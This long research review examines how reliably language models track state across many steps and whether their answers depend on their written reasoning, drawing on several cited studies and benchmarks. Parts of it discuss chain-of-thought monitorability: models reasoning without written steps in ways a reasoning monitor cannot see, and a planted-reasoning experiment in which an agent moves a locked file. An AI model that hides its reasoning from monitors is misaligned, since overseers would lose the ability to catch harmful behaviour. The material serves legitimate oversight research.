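At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right is 79% for 24 steps and 37% for 100. It falls to one half at about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it takes about 693 steps to fall that far, so reducing the error rate tenfold lets a model complete a sequence about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly be noticeable on a test with one-step questions.

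The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate accuracy per swap from the final score. With written steps, Llama 3.1 8B got 42% of Xin's 24-swap problems right and Qwen3-4B got 85%. If the error rate was constant, the models were about 96.4% and 99.3% accurate on each swap. A difference of about three percentage points per swap therefore grows to 43 points after 24 swaps.

Accuracy on a query about a single box declines more slowly and levels off at chance. If each step is 99% accurate and a wrong arrangement of four boxes still has one box right, as in the example, then accuracy on a one-box query is about 52% after 100 swaps, while the probability of an error-free trace is 37%. This difference can account for part of the apparent advantage of a test that asks about single objects.

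### When earlier mistakes lead to new ones

The formula assumes that step 90 is no harder than step 1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its value, adds it to the total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

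Sinha and colleagues count a turn as right if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Carrying an old error forward therefore doesn't lower turn accuracy, so a decline means the model is making new errors more often.

Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion did the task without reasoning before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% per turn or lower to produce that result. Accuracy per turn actually fell as the conversation went on.

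Models were almost perfect on long series of lookups, and on long series of two-number additions, when they had no total to maintain. Accuracy slowly declined when each turn supplied a number to add to a running total, and it declined more when the models also had to look up each number. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maintaining the state is the main source of the decline.

A longer conversation means more text to read, which could lower accuracy even without earlier errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.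 Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way that seems most likely, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Larger model size helped with only one of these effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is good evidence that the errors caused the drop. Observing only that mistakes tend to cluster would be weaker evidence, since difficult items could also produce that pattern.

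### What reasoning training changed

Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding good results after long reasoning. With this mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Gemma 3 models asked to work step by step still got worse when the history contained errors. The comparison with the thinking runs doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the step-by-step runs kept earlier reasoning in the conversation and the thinking runs removed it each time. Sinha and colleagues offer both the training and the removal of earlier reasoning as possible explanations.

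They also read the thinking models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that doesn't use its last total has to add up the words again, so its new total can be correct but inconsistent with a wrong one before it. Recomputing prevents old mistakes from carrying over, but it is a different ability from reliably carrying a state forward, and it takes more work with every turn.

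Reasoning training may also help models notice mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with models trained only to follow instructions. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the study classes as pattern matching, the instruction-only models recovered more often.

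### Later studies and possible remedies

Guo, Wu and Yiu found a similar pattern in 2026. In their traces, 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step contained an error, compared with 8.9% of steps that followed an incorrect one. This supports Sinha and colleagues less than it seems to, because errors would also cluster in traces from weak models or hard problems, even if one error didn't cause the next.

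They also fitted a model in which GPT-4o's error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Under this model, the chance of an error-free trace falls to one half after 22 steps, compared with 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%. They estimated these rates from final accuracy at different lengths rather than measuring errors at each step, so the fit is consistent with self-conditioning but can't establish it as the cause.

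Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied a simpler kind of state. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to report how many it had seen so far, copy a code and add two numbers. In the first set of 20 runs, the count was right on all 8,000 lines. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The inserted text affected the copying and adding much less.

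Serval also replaced one count with a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each new line was consistent with the one before it, so the model carried the error forward but made no lasting new one. Evidently, a single wrong value does not have to cause further mistakes when the update is as easy as adding one. Repeating the true count before every message restored it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable: in a separate test with the irrelevant text, the count recovered for at least five steps in eight of 15 runs, but later went wrong again in four of those eight.

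Serval's first scoring program nearly hid some of these differences because it gave each line only one error label and checked the count before the sum. Once the count was off, the program labeled every later line a counting error, even if the sum was wrong too. Serval then rescored each part separately. State-update traces also need careful scoring, because a grader that only compares each line with the true state will count one early mistake again at every later step.

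To keep errors from spreading, Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their previous total before continuing, with mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of room because the checks took up so much text. Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. It suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) applies a similar idea to longer reasoning by having the model compress its earlier work.

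Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system makes a separate call to a model for each move, showing it only what it needs for that step, and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right one with probability

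pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy per answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. The calculation assumes that repeated answers fail independently. Taking a majority vote on the running total helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the model read the same flawed history each time it answered.

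Removing the history also removes evidence that a model could use to find an earlier mistake. If a new call receives only BADC and the instruction to swap boxes 1 and 4, the correct reply is CADB. Nothing in the prompt shows that BADC should have been BCAD, so the vote has to catch the error at the step where it occurs.

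## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Correct steps are not in themselves evidence of reliance, but state-update tasks make a stronger argument possible. It has three premises:

1. Without written steps, the model cannot solve the item.
2. With written steps, it can.
3. When a researcher changes a step, the answer changes to whatever the altered step implies.

The conclusion is that the model works out each state from the text of the previous one, and the answer from the text of the last. The argument needs all three premises. The steps could raise accuracy through the extra forward passes alone, whatever their content. And the answer could follow an altered step even if the model had another way to find it.

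The argument matters outside puzzles because developers hope to catch harmful behavior by reading a model's reasoning. That works only if the model's behavior depends on the reasoning it writes.

### Planting a false state

Xin tested all three premises on one task in October 2026. Each problem puts the letters A to D in four boxes and lists 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps, with 300 problems of each length. Each model received every problem in four versions, which made 7,200 items per model. In one version, the model wrote the full state after every swap, and in another it could write only the answer. In a third, the prompt contained the first lines of a solution, the last of which gave a false arrangement. The fourth version was a control that Xin did not analyze.

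In the earlier four-box example, the correct lines are BACD, BCAD and DCAB. Suppose the second line reads ADBC instead. A model that applies the last swap, of boxes 1 and 4, to this line answers CDBA. A model that ignores the line or corrects the mistake answers DCAB. Any other answer means the model failed to track the state. Xin's measure of reliance is the share of runs in which both the remaining lines and the answer follow from the false state.

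All 25 models have openly available weights. Ten are Qwen3 models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Three are Gemma 3 models, three are Llama 3 models, and eight are versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. The last is a compressed copy of Qwen3-4B.

Xin counts twelve models as capable because they wrote correct states up to the point of the edit in at least half of their unedited runs. On problems with four or more swaps, their direct answers were right 4.1% of the time on average, about the same as the 4.2% expected from blind guessing. All six problem lengths are even, and an even number of swaps can reach only 12 of the 24 orders. A solver that used this fact and otherwise guessed would score 8.3%, so the direct answers show no sign of even that much tracking.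 One of the twelve, Llama 3.2 3B, was right only 0.2% of the time, far below guessing. This suggests that it often gave no valid answer, so its score is poor evidence of what it could compute.

With written steps, the post-trained Qwen3-14B solved almost every problem at every length. The table shows results for seven of the post-trained models.

| Model | Direct answer right, two swaps | Own steps right up to the edit | Followed the false state | Followed it, where own steps were right |
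|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9% | 23% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 93% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 40% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 15% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 85% | 73% | 76% |

In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the false state 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% at 14 billion. A curve that rises and levels off with the logarithm of size fits these ten models fairly well and reaches its halfway point at about one billion parameters. Post-training made little difference. From 4 billion parameters upward, the two versions of each Qwen3 model were within three percentage points of each other on problems where their own steps had been right. Repairs were rare, at 6% or less for every model.

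### Small models may rely on their steps just as much

Across all 25 models, the rate of following the false state correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the model's own steps. Xin concludes that larger models are more capable and that more capable models rely more on what they write. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the models relied on their steps, and the small ones made mistakes afterward.

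A model counts as following the false state only if it applies every remaining swap correctly. The edit could fall anywhere from the first line to the next-to-last. If the positions were evenly spread, on average as many swaps came after the edit as before it. A model that always built on its latest line would then follow the false state about as often as it got its own early steps right. The third and fourth columns of the table are close for most models, though the small models usually fall somewhat short.

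By a rough calculation, accuracy alone can explain how often Qwen3-1.7B followed the false state. The model solved 45% of the 24-swap problems, which implies about 96.7% accuracy per swap if its error rate was constant. If it relied fully on its written steps and the edits were evenly spread, it should then follow the false state about 84% of the time, close to the observed 85%. The same method fits two other models less well. It gives 78% for Gemma 3 4B, which followed the false state 85% of the time, and 55% for the version of Qwen3-1.7B without post-training, which followed it 38% of the time.

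Xin anticipated part of this issue and repeated the analysis using only problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit. On these problems, Qwen3-0.6B followed the edit 44% of the time, up from 18%. Among the twelve capable models, larger ones still tended to follow the edit more often (a rank correlation of 0.80). Xin takes this to mean that a small model's answer depends less on its steps even when the steps are right.

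Checking the steps before the edit doesn't rule out later mistakes by a small model such as Qwen3-0.6B. The way it failed also points to mistakes rather than independence from the written steps. It returned to the true states in 3% of runs, reached some other wrong result in 55%, and gave no usable answer in 24%. If it got its answers from somewhere other than the written steps, it should have been right more often. Measuring how often the same model finishes correctly from a true state planted at the same place would settle the matter.

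The largest models rely almost entirely on the written steps, however this dispute is resolved. The claim that reliance grows with model size does depend on the dispute, and the evidence for it is weak. The OLMo 2 versions don't add evidence because none became accurate enough on the task to show how reliance changes during training.

### Why earlier studies found less reliance in larger models

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known earlier work, suggested the opposite. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and checked whether its answer changed. On AQuA, which consists of algebra word problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions,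 it did so less than 10% of the time.

One of their examples shows why ordinary questions make the results hard to interpret. If 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, then 7.2% of people own at least four. The inserted mistake changed the 24% to 20%. The model multiplied correctly and got 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67%. The answer changed, but the problem doesn't determine which of the available options a model that relies on the altered step should choose. In the box task, by contrast, a false state and the remaining swaps determine exactly one answer.

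The finding about size came from a simpler measure. Lanham and colleagues counted how often models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters gave different answers with and without written steps. They used this measure because it took less computation than the experiments with inserted mistakes and ranked the eight question sets in much the same order. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, answers changed less often in larger models and on easier sums.

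This measure has to be low on easy questions. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% on the easiest science set both with and without steps. Its two answers can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so they could differ on at most 8% of the questions, whatever role the steps played. On four or more swaps, Qwen3-14B made almost no errors when it wrote steps and had about 4% accuracy when it did not, so its two answers must differ at least 95% of the time. The measure therefore suggests weak reliance on the steps in the first case and strong reliance in the second, but the main difference between the cases is whether the model could answer correctly without them.

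*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. Larger Llama 2 models also changed their answers less often. Some of the weakest models rarely changed theirs either, but this was because they tended to pick one letter, such as A, whatever the question was. To correct for this, the researchers divided the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled. The corrected score is a measure of unfaithfulness, so a high value is supposed to mean that the steps mattered little.

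Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in this score (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the measure, and the correction helps explain the result. A model that always picks A gets a score of 1, because neither the steps nor the shuffling changes its letter. A model that always picks the correct answer keeps the same letter after a random shuffle of four options only a quarter of the time, so its score can reach 4. Greater accuracy therefore raises the score even if the model's use of its steps hasn't changed.

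Xin presents the correlation of 0.99 as confirmation of this link between accuracy and measured faithfulness. However, the two results link them in opposite directions, since more accurate models appeared to rely less on their written steps in the multiple-choice study and more in the box task. Both patterns make sense if reliance depends mainly on whether the model needs the steps. Xin reconciles the findings the same way, citing a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade monitoring of their reasoning when a task makes that reasoning necessary.

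### Did the models just follow the format?

The prompts in Xin's experiment contained three solved examples in which each line follows from the one before. The models ran without a thinking mode and always chose the most probable next token. Under these conditions, a model may continue from a false line simply because it is copying the pattern in the examples.

The two-swap problems suggest that the post-trained Qwen3-14B used the written state even when it could have found the answer without it. The model could solve 58% of these problems with no written steps. Yet across all lengths, it failed to follow the false state in only about seven of 1,800 runs. Even if all of those failures were on two-swap problems, it followed the false state on at least 97% of the 300 problems of that length.

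The lines above the false one are still correct, so a model can recover from the edit by starting at the last correct line. If line 10 is false, the model can return to line 9 and apply two swaps. Xin therefore overstates the difficulty in arguing that a model could recover only by silently redoing every swap from the start. Qwen3-14B could often combine two swaps without writing anything, but it still repaired almost none of the edits.

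A model that follows a format by copying the latest line and applying the next swap does compute its answer from the text. But because it may be using the text only to follow the format, a change in its answer when a step is edited doesn't prove that it needed the step. Nor does the change show whether models use their text the same way when they reason in their own words.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested less regimented reasoning. Its models act as agents that move files, and each task history has two versions, one in which a particular file is locked and one in which it is unlocked. When the agent was given the locked version with reasoning written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases with Qwen3-8B and 41 of 104 with Qwen3.5-9B. The reasoning therefore affected the action, but far less reliably than a planted state affects the answer in the box task.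 Changing only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked changed the choice of file in just one case.

A monitor would look at those sentences first, yet altering them had almost no effect. The rest of the reasoning may have been enough to produce the same action, for example through a plan that named the file to move. A box-swap trace has no such surrounding text. Each state appears only once, so editing it removes all the written evidence for it except what a reader can work out from earlier lines. This lack of repetition may explain much of the near-total reliance on the written steps in Xin's results.

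The result can also depend on what happens after the edit. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) covers three benchmarks, one of which requires tracking open brackets. It corrupts a step and then deletes all the later ones, and Xin reports that corrupting late steps had little effect on the models' confidence in their answers. Xin's models instead wrote the remaining lines themselves, so a false state could pass from line to line until it reached the answer. The two procedures measure different things, so a low score on the first doesn't contradict a high score on the second.

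### Repairs, filler and corrupted training

Tests that insert errors into the written steps count every correction as a sign that the model doesn't rely on those steps. This can penalize a model for being careful. Xin cites a 2026 study by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal in which larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones when mathematical solutions contained errors. A wrong sum usually conflicts with numbers still in the problem, so a good solver can notice and correct it.

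For monitoring, it matters whether the repair is visible. If a model writes "line 10 is wrong" and redoes the swap, its answer still depends on the text, because it depends on the written correction. If it writes the false state, says nothing about it and gives the right answer, some of the computation happened outside the text. A repair rate that combines the two cases can't separate visible correction from hidden reasoning. The distinction hardly matters for Xin's models, since they made so few repairs, but it would for models that think at length before answering. If a thinking model recomputes a running total from the original words, as Qwen3 did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, a test that plants an error in an earlier answer would make the model look independent of its text, even though it may have relied heavily on the new reasoning it had just written.

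Written steps might help only because they give the model more forward passes. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest solution, and found no gain in accuracy. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in 2024 that models can use this kind of filler for some of their computation, so other models might still benefit from it.

Filler is still a poor explanation of Xin's results. If the lines had only given the model extra time, the arrangement written in them would not have mattered, but the planted states determined the answers. Filler also can't do everything that real steps can. The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry intermediate results back into the model. They allow more parallel computation but don't increase the number of layers between the problem and the answer.

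Stechly and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on corrupted traces can still answer well. This is a serious objection to the claim that good answers after written steps prove the steps meaningful. The first two premises could hold even if the text made no sense as a record of the solution, because a model might have learned to use it in a way that no reader would recognize. The objection is weaker when altering a step changes the answer exactly as an ordinary reading of the altered step predicts. Corrupted text could still play a role in the computation, but a model that treated "1:A 2:D 3:B 4:C" as meaningless would not be expected to produce the arrangement that results from swapping those contents.

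Xin also acknowledges that a model may follow an edit to its written steps and still run a parallel computation inside the network. The poor answers without written steps make this unlikely for these models on longer problems, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that a model can't solve the problem without the steps.

### Whether models will keep needing the steps

Theory does not guarantee that models will always need written steps to track four objects. As explained earlier, some fixed number of layers is enough to track four objects however many swaps there are, so the direct answers in Xin's study failed because the models had not learned a method that is possible in theory. Accuracy on two swaps already rises with model size. For other kinds of update, some models already manage without written steps, as GPT-5.2 does on short running totals.

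Nanda's *nocot-bench* (2026) tracks this ability across 284 models. The benchmark generates problems at graded levels of difficulty and requires an immediate answer, and a reply that shows reasoning counts as wrong. From the results it estimates one ability score θ per model and one difficulty b per level, with the probability of a correct answer given by

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(b − θ)),

where c is the score that guessing would get. The published index is 100 + 14.43θ, so ten more points double the odds of solving a problem at any level, leaving guessing aside. A model with an index of 100 has an ability equal to the average difficulty of the benchmark's 64 main levels.

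*The NCRI domains* describes several state-update tasks with examples. In one, a customer changes a bakery order over five messages, such as by asking to swap the second and fifth items, and the model has to name the item at a given position. In another, a configuration file goes through 9 to 13 changes, only some of which affect the value the model is asked for. In the task that tests depth most directly, the model starts with a number from 1 to 20 and applies rules such as "If it is bigger than 10, subtract 9; otherwise double it". This task has three levels, with 2 to 3, 6 to 8, and 12 steps.

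These tasks differ in fitted difficulty. To have an even chance, beyond guessing, a model needs an index of about 120 on bakery orders that refer to items by their neighbors, about 170 on six to eight number rules, and 177 on twelve. At least two models did better than guessing on the twelve-rule level, but this is a low standard, because five correct answers out of 20 are enough to meet it when the guessing rate is 10%. A model can also reach the right number by a wrong path, since halving and rounding up turns both 7 and 8 into 4. Swaps never merge two states in this way, so success on twelve rules would not mean success on twelve swaps.

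The best models may be well ahead of the rest. Nanda tried 24 sets of harder problems and kept the 12 on which at least two models beat guessing. On each of the other 12, only one model beat guessing.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a measurement based on math problems. According to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without written steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people. They don't translate into a number of dependent steps, because a student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that the model already knows.

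*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates that, without written steps, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. Astra clearly improved on tasks that require serial reasoning, including puzzles and lookups where each result determines the next. These tasks are more relevant to state tracking than the math problems are. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found that the task length at which earlier models succeeded half the time doubled roughly every year, and had predicted from that trend that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

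Part of the change may come from a new kind of network. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This lets the model perform more dependent operations in sequence on each pass than its number of separate layers suggests. The theoretical limit for five or more objects still applies if the number of repetitions is fixed, though it may take effect only at greater lengths, but it no longer holds if the number can grow with the problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without written steps improves with some architectural changes and also when the base model predicts text better. The second cause is harder to avoid because developers train base models to predict text well.

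These sources show that each new model has to be tested to find out whether it can track swaps without writing anything, and that a result for models with up to 14 billion parameters is weak evidence about Astra. None of them shows that a current model can track 24 swaps among four boxes this way.

### Tasks where the steps are optional

The argument holds for Xin's larger models on problems with at least four swaps. These models failed without written steps, succeeded with them, and, when given false steps, gave the answers those steps implied. The most plausible explanation is that they computed the result through the text. This doesn't necessarily apply to problems that a model can solve without written steps. On those problems, the steps may still determine the answer, as they did for Qwen3-14B on two swaps, or may hardly affect it, as on the easy science questions.

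Inserting an error into a model's written steps tests whether the model uses them, and measuring its accuracy without written steps tests whether it needs them. Both tests are useful because a model that uses the steps without needing them could stop using them after further training, with no drop in accuracy to reveal the change. If the model needed the steps, its accuracy would drop when it stopped using them.

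Real tasks often mix steps that need written reasoning with steps that don't. An agent that reorganizes a large set of files may need written notes to remember where everything is, and its answers about locations may depend entirely on those notes. But it could decide to delete a file in a single forward pass. Evidence that the agent relies on its notes to track files is not evidence that the notes reveal how it decided to delete one.

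## How long a sequence current models can follow

The number of updates a current model can follow depends on the kind of update, the wording, how much space it has to write out steps, and whether it may run code. Petty and colleagues released the StateBench benchmark in November 2026 with *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. StateBench varies the kind of update and the wording, and covers the widest range of lengths.

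### One problem in four versions

Each StateBench item begins as a random series of swaps mixed with 1 to 64 overwrites. A program rewrites the series into four versions, one for each of the levels described earlier. All four versions have the same number of variables and assignments in the same positions, so the length of the list can't explain why a model solves one version and fails another.

The items contain from about ten to 64,000 assignments, and the longest prompts approach a million tokens. Each swap takes three assignments, so 64,000 assignments make about 21,000 swaps. In the longest swap items, a value can depend on a chain of about 32,000 earlier assignments. The write-once and overwrite versions have no such chains, because the text states every value directly.

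Petty and colleagues tested three groups of models. They trained small networks of 275 million parameters on items with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on items up to 250 times longer. Open pretrained models that had not been trained on the task chose among five possible final states, so chance accuracy was 20%. Four commercial models released in September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to produce the final state themselves, so guessing would help little.

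| Models | Write once and overwrite | Self-reference | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers trained on the task | good at training lengths, worse beyond them | good at training lengths, worse beyond them | not fully learned even at training lengths |
| Small recurrent networks trained on the task | correct up to 64,000 assignments | correct up to 64,000 assignments | correct at training lengths; the best design lasts to roughly 2,500 assignments |
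| Open 7-billion-parameter models | good on write-once, about 90% on overwrite, lower on long inputs | unreliable | chance at every length |
| Commercial models | strong | falls to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens | falls to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The sequence length at which the small transformers' accuracy began to fall depended on how the network represented a token's position. With rotary embeddings, the usual method, accuracy began to fall at about ten times the training length. With no explicit position signal, it fell as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

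The open models failed on swaps even though the shortest items contain only two or three of them. Petty and colleagues also reported each model's best score across six text formats, which should have raised the scores. One of the 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 Hybrid, mixes attention with recurrent layers that can, in theory, handle all four levels. Much smaller networks of the same mixed type learned swaps when trained on them. Ordinary pretraining evidently did not teach Olmo 3 Hybrid to use that capacity, at least when it had to choose an answer without writing anything.

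### What the commercial scores leave open

The commercial models' limit is measured in tokens, so the equivalent number of updates is a rough estimate. An assignment takes roughly 5 to 25 tokens, depending on the format. Inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens could therefore contain from about a hundred to a few thousand swaps.

More seriously, Petty and colleagues do not report how much reasoning the commercial models could do, how long their replies could be, or whether they could run code. If the models answered directly, it would not be surprising that they failed after a few hundred swaps. If they wrote out every state, some of the failures may have come from a limit on output. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 28 reasoning tokens per swap on Lee's longest documents. At that rate, the longest StateBench items would take about 600,000 reasoning tokens. The results show that these models, as the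 researchers ran them, did not solve long items at the two harder levels, but we can't tell from them whether the models lost track of the state or reached an output limit.

The contrast between levels is better evidence, provided that all versions ran under the same settings. The models could evidently read prompts of this length and find the last value assigned to a variable, but they failed to combine many changes. Their trouble began at the self-reference level, which an idealized transformer can handle at any length, so the conjectured limit on swaps of five or more objects can't explain it.

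### Magic numbers and spreadsheet cells

StateBench words the same sequence in six ways. One version is plain code, and four others describe spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people in rooms and colored lights. The sixth imitates RULER, a 2024 test of long inputs in which the model must find "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated text. In the spreadsheet version, one update reads "Copy the current contents of cell C1 into cell A1." In the RULER-style version, the same update changes the magic number for "hollow" to the one currently assigned to "golden".

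On write-once items, where no value ever changes, small pretrained models were nearly perfect in the RULER format and close to chance on the same items in the spreadsheet format. The smaller models could not reliably look up a value in the spreadsheet wording, since these items have no updates to combine. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer inputs when the text looked like RULER.

Petty and colleagues don't establish the cause. Pretrained models may have seen more text that resembles RULER, which developers have used widely to test long inputs. The filler could also help on long inputs, because it leaves room for fewer updates in a prompt with a given number of tokens. Either way, a score from one format can overstate or understate how well a model would track the same updates in an office document.

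### Cups, coins and code commits

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) describe the settings for the commercial models they tested more fully in *LEAPS*, a benchmark from Princeton and the trading firm Jane Street. They tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and extended the range to 512,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran these five at medium reasoning effort. They instructed models not to rely on code, and gave those that reason before answering about 16,000 extra tokens to do so.

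Six of the twelve tasks concern state tracking. The cups task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and every update swaps two cups on one table. The model must say where the balls are on just one table, so about 99% of the swaps are irrelevant. If a sentence such as "On table 58, swap cups 2 and 4" takes a dozen tokens, the longest inputs hold about 40,000 swaps, of which about 400 matter. At Sonnet 5.5's rate of 28 tokens per swap, a model could just about write out those 400 within its budget, but not all 40,000.

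Many models tried anyway, and in one example a Qwen 3.5 model was still listing swaps one by one when it ran out of tokens. The task therefore tests both whether a model ignores the other tables and whether it can track the balls.

The coins task has piles of coins instead of cups. Most updates add or remove one coin, and 10% swap two piles. In an early version, additions and removals were equally likely, and Yen and colleagues noticed that repeating the starting numbers was a very good strategy. They fixed this by giving each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink. When they raised the share of swaps to 90%, scores on shorter inputs dropped by as much as half, which fits with swaps being harder than sums. At 128,000 tokens, the selected models scored about 60% on both versions, worse than a solver that repeats the starting numbers.

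At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models were often no better than naive guessing on three synthetic tasks, which involved cups, coins and a stock market's list of open orders. The same models were nearly always right when they only had to find a fact in a text of that length.

Yen and colleagues also give averages across the six tracking tasks, measured in standard deviations from the mean of all models and lengths. The five commercial models scored almost the same at 8,000 tokens, between 1.92 and 2.07, but differed more at 128,000 tokens, from 0.52 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naive guessing scored −0.40 at that length.

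With reasoning, the open model Qwen3.5-35B averaged 0.97 at 8,000 tokens, compared with 0.46 for its base version, which answers directly. At 16,000 tokens, the reasoning model did worse than the base version, averaging −0.23 against 0.29. By 128,000 tokens, the reasoning model's average had fallen to −0.93, well below guessing. A model that has lost track but still names a cup does about as well as guessing, so a score that low suggests that many replies contained no answer. Doubling the reasoning budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought little further gain.

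The most realistic of these tasks uses a public code repository. The prompt shows the repository's files as they were at the start of a month in 2026, followed by the changes programmers made, and the model has to reproduce three to five lines as they stand at the end. Copying the original file scores zero because the questions cover only lines that changed. But a record of code changes normally prints the new lines in full, so much of the work is finding the latest version of a passage. This is closer to tracking an overwrite than a swap, so a model could do well on this task and still fail at tracking swapped cups.

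### The "Deterministic Horizon"

In mid-2026, Guo, Wu and Yiu defined a model's deterministic horizon as the number of steps at which its accuracy falls to 50%. They measured horizons in twelve models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini.

Their main task is the sorting task described earlier, with 8, 12 or 16 numbers and a given target order. The model chooses the swaps itself. This is easy in principle, because swapping any two neighbors that are in the wrong order relative to the target brings the row one step closer to it. The prompt includes an instruction to write out the resulting row after every swap. In a second condition, the model has a search program that takes the starting row and the target and returns a complete list of swaps.

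The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy by the smallest number of swaps that solves the problem.

| Swaps needed | Written steps only | With the search program |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

On problems that need more than 20 swaps, the twelve models scored 17% to 42% with written steps and 76% to 94% with the program. The second range is weak evidence of tracking ability, because the program solved the problem and the model only had to call it and copy the result. The remaining errors came from formatting, parsing and transcription. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that the gap is an upper limit on what tools can add, because their program never makes mistakes.

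The horizon also depends on the arbitrary choice of a 50% success threshold. For a 95% chance of success, the same fitted curve gives GPT-4o a horizon of about 2.4 steps. Ranking models by horizon doesn't always give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 steps against 22), but GPT-4o was more accurate on problems that need more than 20 swaps (28.3% against 24.6%).

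### Is the limit architectural?

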